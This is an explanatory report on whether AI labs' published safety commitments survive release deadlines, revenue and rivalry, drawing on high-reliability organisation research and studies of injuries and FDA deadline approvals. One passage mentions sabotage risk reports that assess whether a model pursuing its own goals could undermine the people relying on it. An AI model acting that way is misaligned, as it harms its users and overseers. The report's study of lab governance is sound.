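# Do AI labs' safety commitments hold under deadline and revenue pressure?

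## What have AI labs promised, and what puts the promises under pressure?

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to do, or not do, something for the sake of safety. The companies that matter most here, known in the field as labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. All three have published rules for handling models that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Those rules have been voluntary for most of the time since 2023.

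The same companies compete to release models first, sign up customers and please investors. Testing for another month or withholding a finished model can hurt them in any of these efforts. Anyone judging a lab's record therefore needs to know exactly what it promised and what it stood to lose by keeping that promise.

### Five kinds of promise

The loosest kind of promise is a statement of priority, in which leaders say how safety ranks among the company's goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. He said Anthropic would not rush to train or release its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because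 Amodei named neither a test for when confidence is high enough nor a person to decide.

A pause pledge is a more definite promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic made the best-known one in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. Because the pledge has a trigger and a consequence, an outsider can in principle check whether it was kept, though the lab usually does the measuring.

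Process promises commit a lab to steps such as testing a model before release or publishing a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and their results. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the risk that a model pursuing its own goals would undermine the people relying on it. Anthropic (2026) announced the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 in its public log of changes to the policy. Process promises are the easiest to score because anyone can check whether the document exists, but that check doesn't distinguish a thin report from a thorough one.

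Labs have also promised resources, meaning staff, money or computing power. In the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promised to "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-funded attackers. It gave no budget or head count for this work, so it is free to decide what counts as enough. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Reporting that share does not oblige Anthropic to maintain it.

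Finally, labs set limits on what customers may do with their models. These limits are likely to cause conflict because they set the lab against someone who wants to pay it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an independent nonprofit's graded review of nine companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all backed away from bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

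### The main documents

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, among them to test models before release and report publicly on what the models can and cannot do. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies went further and agreed to publish safety frameworks; four more joined later. A safety framework links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the lab must strengthen those safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and counted twelve published ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

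Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The edition of 8 July 2026 was the ninth, and the fifth that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development. OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

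METR also compared the contents of the twelve frameworks. All twelve provide for their own revision, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Revision is defensible, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test for some of these dangers. But it means that a lab can comply with its framework and still not do what it said two years before. Anthropic openly calls its policy a "living document" and describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

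### Four sources of pressure

Production pressure is pressure to deliver sooner or more cheaply. For the labs, it comes from release dates, revenue and investors, contracts, and rivals, and each of these increases the pressure from the others.

AI labs release new models in quick succession. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models increase customers' usage, and so its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, on 5 November 2026, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release came nine weeks after OpenAI first rated any model Critical,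 and was limited to a small group of vetted customers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

If labs cut anything under pressure, it is likely to be the time for testing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic conceded in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. The concession doesn't prove that this is happening, since companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong.

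On revenue the figures are firmer. Anthropic's sales were $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). An operating profit of $974 million nonetheless turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The main reason, as finanzen.at reported in *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), was $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic had to buy at short notice, at prices well above those of its long-term contracts. (The net loss for the first nine months, about $104 billion, sounds far worse, but $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment to financing agreements.)

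Safeguards use computing power too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. When a lab is short of computing power, that overhead leaves less for paying customers and for training the next model.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the day 17% higher at $97.17 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). The closing price valued the company at about $1.3 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares that options and similar claims could still create (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The offering and a private placement together raised more than $107 billion.

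The new shareholders cannot simply vote the management out, because the founders control a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes. They probably influence the company through its share price instead. The seven founders' combined stake of about 10% was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, many employees also hold shares, and a company that expects to raise more money has reason to want a high share price.

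Anthropic may well need more money because of the contracts it has signed with its suppliers. It has committed to paying around $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* gives $895.4 billion, and finanzen.at gives about $901 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone come to $252 billion, payable "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, so if a delayed launch slowed usage, its income would fall but its bills would not.

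Anthropic is not under much financial pressure over the next year. About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, and the company held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the proceeds of the listing arrived, so it could afford to hold a model back for some months. It has less room further out. Some $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year, while third-quarter sales were running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic can honour these contracts only by growing a good deal more or by raising fresh capital.

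Customer contracts also create pressure, because a large customer can ask a lab to drop a restriction. After Anthropic refused such a request from the Defense Department, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but Axios reported that critics think the agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens.

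That episode also shows how competition puts pressure on promises. A lab that refuses a customer loses the business, and the customer may get much the same thing from a rival. OpenAI is also close behind Anthropic in the capital markets. In October 2026 it was telling investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to an unnamed source cited by Reuters; OpenAI declined to comment. It may list its own shares as early as 2027. A lab can also lose its lead quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. That is one commentator's reading, and Anthropic still grew 45% in those three months.

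The labs cite rivals as a reason to make promises conditional. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. Since February 2026, its promise to delay a dangerous model has depended on whether it believes it has a significant lead. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading labs' recent calls for an option to slow down or pause were similarly hedged, and that no company committed to move first.

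### What can become of a promise

A lab can keep a promise, miss it, interpret it conveniently without changing the wording, or change the wording. Anthropic's record has an example of each. Kept promises need two examples, one where the lab had to give something up and one where it didn't, because that difference matters.

- Kept at a cost: Anthropic held to its two limits on military use and forfeited the Pentagon contract.
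- Kept when it cost nothing, or nearly nothing: Anthropic published the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 as promised. That took staff time, but the company mentioned no postponed launch or lost sale.
- Missed: in 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out.
- Reinterpreted: in the same period it replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It acknowledged that one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first, and it had gone ahead without one.
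- Rewritten: in October 2024 it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

Most of these cases are public because Anthropic keeps a log and admitted its lapses in it. Outsiders can find fewer lapses at a lab that publishes less, so counting admitted failures would make more open labs look worse. Anthropic says that its lapses posed minimal risk, that the three extra days produced better evaluations, and that a longer interval prevents rushed ones, which is plausible for a delay of three days.

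Some revisions make the rules stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the trust that helps govern it the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. It matters whether a revision requires more or less of the lab, and whether it came just as the old wording was about to restrict what the lab could do.

Most kept promises are weak evidence of a lab's priorities, because even a lab that puts the launch first will publish a safety report if doing so doesn't slow it down or lose it money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a promise conflicts with speed or revenue, a lab that puts safety first keeps it nine times in ten and a lab that puts the launch first keeps it three times in ten. Seeing such a promise kept triples the odds that the lab puts safety first. Without that conflict, both labs keep the promise nearly every time, so seeing it kept hardly changes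 the odds. Similarly, missing a deadline that a lab had no reason to miss is evidence of poor organisation more than of greed. A decision reveals the priority a lab actually gives safety, its enacted priority, only when safety conflicts with speed or money.

Such conflicts are rarer and messier than one would like, and some promises are never tested by one. Anthropic gave up its unconditional pause pledge in February 2026 because it foresaw having to stop while others went on. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so nobody can now find out whether it would have kept the pledge.

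It can also be hard to tell how much a company expected to lose by keeping a promise. Anthropic lost the Defense Department's business, but in the days after its refusal Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Outsiders can only estimate the loss its leaders expected when they decided. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, reports that the company paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases. Holding back a finished model reduces sales, but releasing one that misbehaves also drives away customers and invites lawsuits, so it is unclear how much of even an expensive delay was for safety.

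## How can one tell whether safety really comes first in an organisation?

Airlines, refineries and space agencies also say that safety comes first, and outsiders have long wanted a way to check. Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin started the best-known research on the question at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group looked for organisations that seemed certain to have disasters but hardly ever did, and observed them at work, whereas people who study disasters usually work backwards from an accident. They called these high-reliability organisations (HROs), meaning organisations that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

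Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they wrote that the carriers worked closest to the "edge of the envelope" and were the hardest to explain. Grid operators and air traffic controllers relied on long training, careful selection and stable teams. The carriers had young and largely inexperienced crews, replaced half their officers each year, and had to rebuild their way of working about every eighteen months. The researchers nonetheless judged that the Navy performed very well.

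They closely observed two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. In 1987 they had not yet compared the carriers much with other organisations.

### How a junior sailor can stop the flight deck

A jet landing on a carrier hooks a cable stretched across the deck, and arresting-gear engines below brake the cable. Sailors have to set these engines for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. The cable can tear the hook out of the tail if they set an engine for too heavy an aircraft, and the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea if they set it for too light a one. Four separate teams set the four engines by hand, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening in for a setting that sounds wrong.

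If the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck sees loose equipment in the path of a landing jet, he has no time to consult the steep chain of command above him. Rochlin and colleagues report that he has "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flight operations at once. Officers may review and even criticise his decision afterwards, but they will not punish him if he was wrong, and they will often congratulate him in public if he was right.

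HRO researchers call this "deference to expertise", which means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. The sailor knows far less than the captain about running a carrier, but for those few seconds he knows more about the deck. The rule against punishment matters as much as the authority, because he would hesitate if a false alarm could end his career.

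Most decisions on an aircraft carrier are less urgent than an emergency on deck, and the crew settle them by arguing. To plan the next day's flying, officers from many units negotiate in person and by phone over how to balance the mission against training, maintenance and aircraft handling. Each resists demands that would endanger the safety or later performance of his own unit, and a superior gives an order only in the rare case where they cannot agree. An AI company deciding whether a model is ready is more like these officers planning flights than a crew handling an emergency, because its experts have days or weeks to object, though executives can use that time to pressure them.

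By the 250,000th landing on the carrier Enterprise, in April 1987, its crew had made about a million engine settings and had no record of a wrong one that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years. Nobody could say how many errors the crews had caught in time, because the Navy did not document them.

### From the flight deck to general principles

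Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, shifted attention from the structure of HROs to the way their members think and notice things, which they called "collective mindfulness". In a later book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles, which *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the field, summarises:

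- Preoccupation with failure: people treat small anomalies as early warnings, and managers want to hear bad news.
- Reluctance to simplify: nobody files an odd event under a familiar, harmless heading, as senior NASA managers did when foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during lift-off.
- Sensitivity to operations: executives know what is happening in the daily work.
- Commitment to resilience: people and equipment can take over when something breaks, so that one fault doesn't stop everything.
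- Deference to expertise: senior people don't substitute their own judgement for that of subordinates who know more.

To test the Berkeley work, the political scientist Scott Sagan drew up a different list of its conditions for safety in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He summed up its premise as being that well-run organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" if they meet what come down to four conditions. Leaders put safety first and tell everyone so, clearly and consistently. The organisation has redundancy, meaning spare equipment and more than one channel for information and decisions. People close to a danger have the authority to act on it, within a strong culture maintained through recruitment and constant training. The organisation also learns from accidents and near misses, and rehearses failures that haven't happened yet.

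The 2019 essay notes that Weick and Sutcliffe don't highlight the first condition on Sagan's list, a high priority for safety among top managers. It adds that this priority "unavoidably competes with cost and profit pressures". It also notes that their book doesn't give prominence to having a safety executive with real power who sits outside the business side of the company.

Staff at an AI lab could notice every weak warning sign and study each one patiently, and the chief executive could listen to them and still launch on schedule. Deference to expertise would prevent that only if the experts had the authority to make the decision, as well as a chance to give their views.

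### Why a leader's statement predicts little

In an often-cited 1991 article, La Porte and Consolini reported that leaders of high-reliability organisations prioritise both performance and safety, and that everyone agrees about this. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) replied that such agreement is "almost never possible", because the two goals often conflict. It argued that organisations call safety their "number one priority" and then often decide otherwise. One of its examples is NASA before it lost Columbia. Managers kept saying that safety was the main goal, but the agency gave all its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the deadline for launching a section of the International Space Station.

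A statement that safety comes first predicts little about what an organisation will do, mainly because it is easy to make. Leaders make it whether or not they would delay a launch over safety concerns.

Employees learn whether safety comes first by watching what happens to a colleague who delays a delivery over a safety concern. Psychologists call employees' shared view of how much safety really matters to their managers "safety climate", a term Dov Zohar introduced in 1980. This view is useful evidence because employees have seen the choices their managers make. But outsiders can seldom survey a lab's staff, and asking about its "culture" in general doesn't help them much more. La Porte called organisational culture a "slippery concept", according to *NASA Cultures*.

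"Safety first" cannot be taken literally, since an organisation that always chose the lowest risk would never launch a spacecraft or make a chemical. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, suggest a way round this when they distinguish an organisation's mission from the constraints on it. A chemical plant's mission is to make chemicals, and the duty not to poison the neighbours constrains how its managers may do so.

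One can check whether a lab's leaders put safety first by looking at whether they decide how much risk to accept before they know what they will have to give up to stay within that limit, and whether they then delay a launch rather than loosen the limit. Safety frameworks follow this approach on paper, since a lab sets the capability threshold before it has the model.

### The case against the theory

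The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a much gloomier lesson from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen, however good the operators are, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity) and in which trouble spreads faster than people can respond (tight coupling). He called these normal accidents. Extra safety devices can make matters worse, because they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. If Perrow is right, an organisation whose leaders sincerely put safety first may still have a disaster.

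Perrow's theory fits the accident record badly, though. Leveson and colleagues point out that he put aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous class, yet both have had remarkably few of the accidents he feared. He put manufacturing, including oil refineries and chemical plants, in his safest class, yet many of those plants have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. As engineers, Leveson and her colleagues also object that people choose how complex to make a system and can make it simpler.

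Sagan tested both theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-catastrophes in the archives, although the case had looked strong for the optimists because no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes his account of one from the Cuban missile crisis. Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had kept back one Atlas missile for a test flight planned before the crisis, and were fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it. They launched the test missile on schedule, at four in the morning on 26 October 1962. Everyone at the base may have done exactly what the plan required, but the leaders in Washington, who were closely following the alert status of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about the launch.

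Sagan devotes another chapter to the bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 with four nuclear bombs aboard. The next day, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

Near misses don't settle the argument, because one can read them as proof of either luck or strong defences. Leveson and colleagues make this point about Sagan's collection of near misses, and it applies to any organisation that has had alarming incidents but no catastrophe.

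A more damaging charge is that the Berkeley group picked its organisations by their results. If researchers look only at organisations with good safety records, they cannot tell which habits produced those records, because organisations with bad records may have the same habits. The definition Roberts proposed in 1990 doesn't help much either. It counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is hard to think of an organisation that wouldn't qualify, since the authorities would shut down anything worse. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high compared with many other hazardous activities. The clean record on the Enterprise covered only aircraft lost through wrong engine settings.

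The most important objection for judging AI labs is that the aircraft carriers gave up little by putting safety first. The researchers watched them in peacetime, when the main purpose of flying was practice, so a captain who disliked the weather could cancel the day's flights. Leveson and colleagues argue that safety came first on these ships because hardly anything competed with it, and that in war, speed and the wider battle plan would compete with it.

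There were signs of this even in peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy a "can-do" organisation, visibly reluctant to say "we're not ready" until things had gone badly wrong. In a footnote, they suggested that the Enterprise may have run aground off San Diego partly because of a difficult exercise that combined elements of two that were usually separate.

Even the junior sailor has less authority than it seems. Leveson and colleagues note that he may only call off a landing, and that the jet then climbs back into a nearly empty sky. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A pilot in that position can't see enough to know whether breaking off is safe, so someone who understands the whole system has to arrange the runways and procedures to make it safe.

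### What carries over to AI labs

AI labs lack most of what made the Berkeley organisations reliable. La Porte and Consolini described people who knew "almost everything technical" about what they were doing and whose methods had changed slowly. Carrier flying went through only a few major changes in 75 years, the largest being the jet. A lab's staff often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. Leveson and colleagues doubted that HRO practices would transfer to competitive industries that depend on innovation, and they were writing about industries that changed much more slowly than AI.

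Labs also get very little practice with the failures that matter most. A carrier crew finds out within seconds whether it set the engines correctly, and then does it again. Suppose a lab has released thirty models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release had carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the lab would still have had about a 4% chance of getting through all thirty (0.9^30). So the clean record is fairly good evidence against a risk above one in ten per release, but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in fifty, which would still be appalling. A million engine settings without a lost aircraft are about equally good evidence against a risk above three in a million per setting. The calculation assumes that every release is equally dangerous; if later models are more capable of harm, a good record with earlier ones is even weaker evidence of safety.

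An outsider cannot judge a lab's priorities by whether it has had accidents. A lab that cuts corners may go years without causing serious harm, and a careful one may have an accident through bad luck.

Deference to expertise also needs some adapting, because it is less obvious who the expert is. The engineers who built a model know it best, but they have worked for months towards its release. A biologist or a security specialist may understand the hazard better and the model worse, and neither group can reliably quantify the risk. It is probably sensible for a lab to let the person who knows the hazard best hold a release until someone produces evidence that it is safe enough. People could still disagree about what evidence would be sufficient.

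How much safety a lab gains by delaying a release depends on the case. An unreleased model can't help a stranger build a weapon, and in most cases the lab can release it a month later. But some models may be dangerous even inside the lab, which is why OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at its Critical level. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused, less careful rivals would take the lead. If so, stopping would reduce one danger and increase another. That could be true, but a company that would lose money by stopping also has a financial motive to believe it.

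Another difficulty is time. The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Achieving a safe culture* that safety cultures "evolve gradually" in response to local conditions, past events, the character of the leaders and the mood of the workforce. A lab that doubles its pace in a year leaves little time for habits to form. If it adopts aviation checklists and drills that don't fit its work, staff will probably learn to skip them. Each time skipping a step does no visible harm, the next step becomes easier to skip, a process known as normalisation of deviance.

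Some of the theory of high-reliability organisations (HROs) does apply to AI labs. *Organizational Risks*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, suggests that developers could learn from how HROs prepare for surprises. That seems right, since people can rehearse a response without knowing which failure will come. A lab could also immediately adopt the rule that nobody is punished for raising a mistaken alarm, which requires no technical knowledge. But a lab might do both and still put its launch date ahead of safety.

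The peacetime carrier is a poor model for a lab with a launch date, paying customers and close rivals. A carrier at war would be a better one, but the Berkeley group didn't study that. Their work still suggests that an outsider can look at the moments when someone who knows the hazard wants to stop and someone else wants to go on.

### Three tests for the record

Imagine a lab has announced that it will release a new model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, the head of the team that checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon says the results are unclear and she wants two more weeks.

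When a lab launches a model despite a specialist's doubts about the results, it matters who made the decision. According to the Berkeley account, she should make it, or the launch should at least wait until someone answers her. The lab's written rules may give her the power to hold a release, or only the right to advise the person who has it. If executives overruled her, their reasons also matter. Those reasons might concern the hazard, for example if a second specialist examined the results and thought them clear enough, or the schedule, for example if customers were expecting the model on Tuesday.

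What happened to her afterwards matters for this purpose, but whether she was right does not, just as it doesn't for the sailor. If she lost her job or her influence, the next tester will think harder before speaking up. A lab where no such dispute becomes known gives little evidence either way, because its experts may have had no objections or may have learned not to raise them.

A second test is how large a loss the leaders expected and accepted for the sake of safety. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the cost of a two-week delay. Anthropic's third-quarter sales came to roughly $1.3 billion a week, but releasing a model late would lose only the sales that the model would have added, and some customers would buy later.

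One can also check who had to make sacrifices. If the lab had kept its Tuesday launch by having the testers cram two weeks of work into a weekend, it could say that it had met the date and completed the tests. But it would have made no concession on the schedule, and the tests would probably have been worse.

The remaining test is whether the lab keeps the rule after the first time it slows the lab down or loses it money. Suppose the lab waits the two weeks, loses a large customer to a rival, and then amends its framework so that unclear results no longer hold up a release. The lab kept its promise once, but the next tester who asks for more time will be refused. On the flight deck, by contrast, the sailor keeps his authority even after he makes mistakes, which is why crews go on relying on it.

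A change to a safety rule after a painful case may be an improvement. The United States changed its practice the day after the Thule crash and made it safer. A lab might also discover that a test measures the wrong thing, and then it would have no good reason to keep the rule. One should ask whether the lab learned something new about the hazard or only about how burdensome the rule is, and whether it replaced the rule with anything as demanding. Weakening a rule shortly before it would constrain the lab also counts against the lab, though less than dropping the rule once it has done so.

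## What do deadlines and earnings targets do to safety in other industries?

Factories, drug regulators and aircraft makers have worked under production pressure for decades, and many have to record what goes wrong. Economists and political scientists have used those records to estimate how much harm the pressure does. Accident investigators have studied individual disasters to reconstruct how people who meant to be careful came to take a fatal risk.

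### Injuries at firms that only just meet forecasts

Analysts publish forecasts of each listed company's quarterly profit, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. eBay's share price fell 22% after it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Managers who are about to miss by a cent or two therefore have good reason to look for ways to increase that quarter's profit.

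Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether companies cut back on safety to meet earnings forecasts. They matched the injury records that American workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' financial results. The data covered more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They compared firms that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, with firms that missed it or beat it by more.

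The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees if its parent company had only just met its earnings forecast, and 3.69 otherwise. In a factory with 1,000 workers, that is about five extra injuries a year. After adjusting for other differences between the firms, the estimated increase is roughly 12%, and a summary from the researchers' university gives a range of 5% to 15%.

Injuries at these firms rose when managers cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, and when each employee produced more. Companies don't report what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a much broader category of overheads instead.

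They also had to infer the pressure from how a firm's earnings compared with its forecast. A firm that landed a cent above its forecast by luck would look pressured, while one that strained to reach it and failed would count as a miss. A rush of orders could also raise both profits and injuries without any firm trading safety for money. But in that case, firms that beat their forecasts easily should have had even more injuries, and they had fewer.

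The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries and in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance. It was also weaker at firms with a lot of government work, because governments often turn away bidders with poor safety records. So managers seem to let safety slip mainly where the consequences come late or go unnoticed.

### Injuries at firms short of money

A firm may also neglect safety because it cannot easily pay for it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending is easy to cut because it pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, and serious accidents are so rare that a manager can hardly show what the money bought. They cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Federal investigators blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace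 a worn valve.

Cohn and Wardlaw's data cover 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. For the 7,918 workplaces with more than one yearly record, they compared each workplace with itself over time. When the parent firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22 cents for each dollar of assets, the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries were not associated with later debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. But Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

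They got closer to a cause by looking at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- From August 2007 lenders stopped refinancing many loans, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due.
- Between 2002 and 2008 the oil price rose from about $25 a barrel to over $130, so oil companies had more to spend on their other businesses.

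Injuries fell when firms' cash flow increased and rose when it decreased. The effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow ranged from 8.4% to 11.9% of the average injury rate. All three comparisons have weaknesses. Firms with debts falling due in the credit crisis already differed from the others, and the oil comparison covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms. But the weaknesses differ, and another explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three.

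Anthropic is newly listed and has ample cash for the next year, so the pressure to meet earnings forecasts that Caskey and Ozel studied is probably the more immediate of the two.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then let the FDA collect fees from the companies, and in exchange the agency agreed to decide 90% of applications by a deadline, which was six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months (ten from 1997) for the rest. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

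In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the study's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the study had put many drugs in the wrong group. Janet Woodcock, the agency's head of drugs, denied that the deadline pressured the agency into approving drugs. "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready," she said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug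 safety*.

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. He admitted missing four or five black-box warnings and said that the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". The correction reduced the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. Those percentages amount to only about 13 drugs with safety problems in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors can change the result considerably.

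Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied the question again with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. If a high-priority drug was still under review, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve it in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold from its sixth-month level. Before 1992, approvals did not peak in the sixth month.

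Among 337 drugs followed after approval, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is probably based on few cases.

Carpenter and his co-authors think the harm comes from the final stage of a review, when officials settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. They say an agency might rush that stage because everyone can see a missed deadline, which would have put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, while a poor decision may not be discovered for years, if ever.

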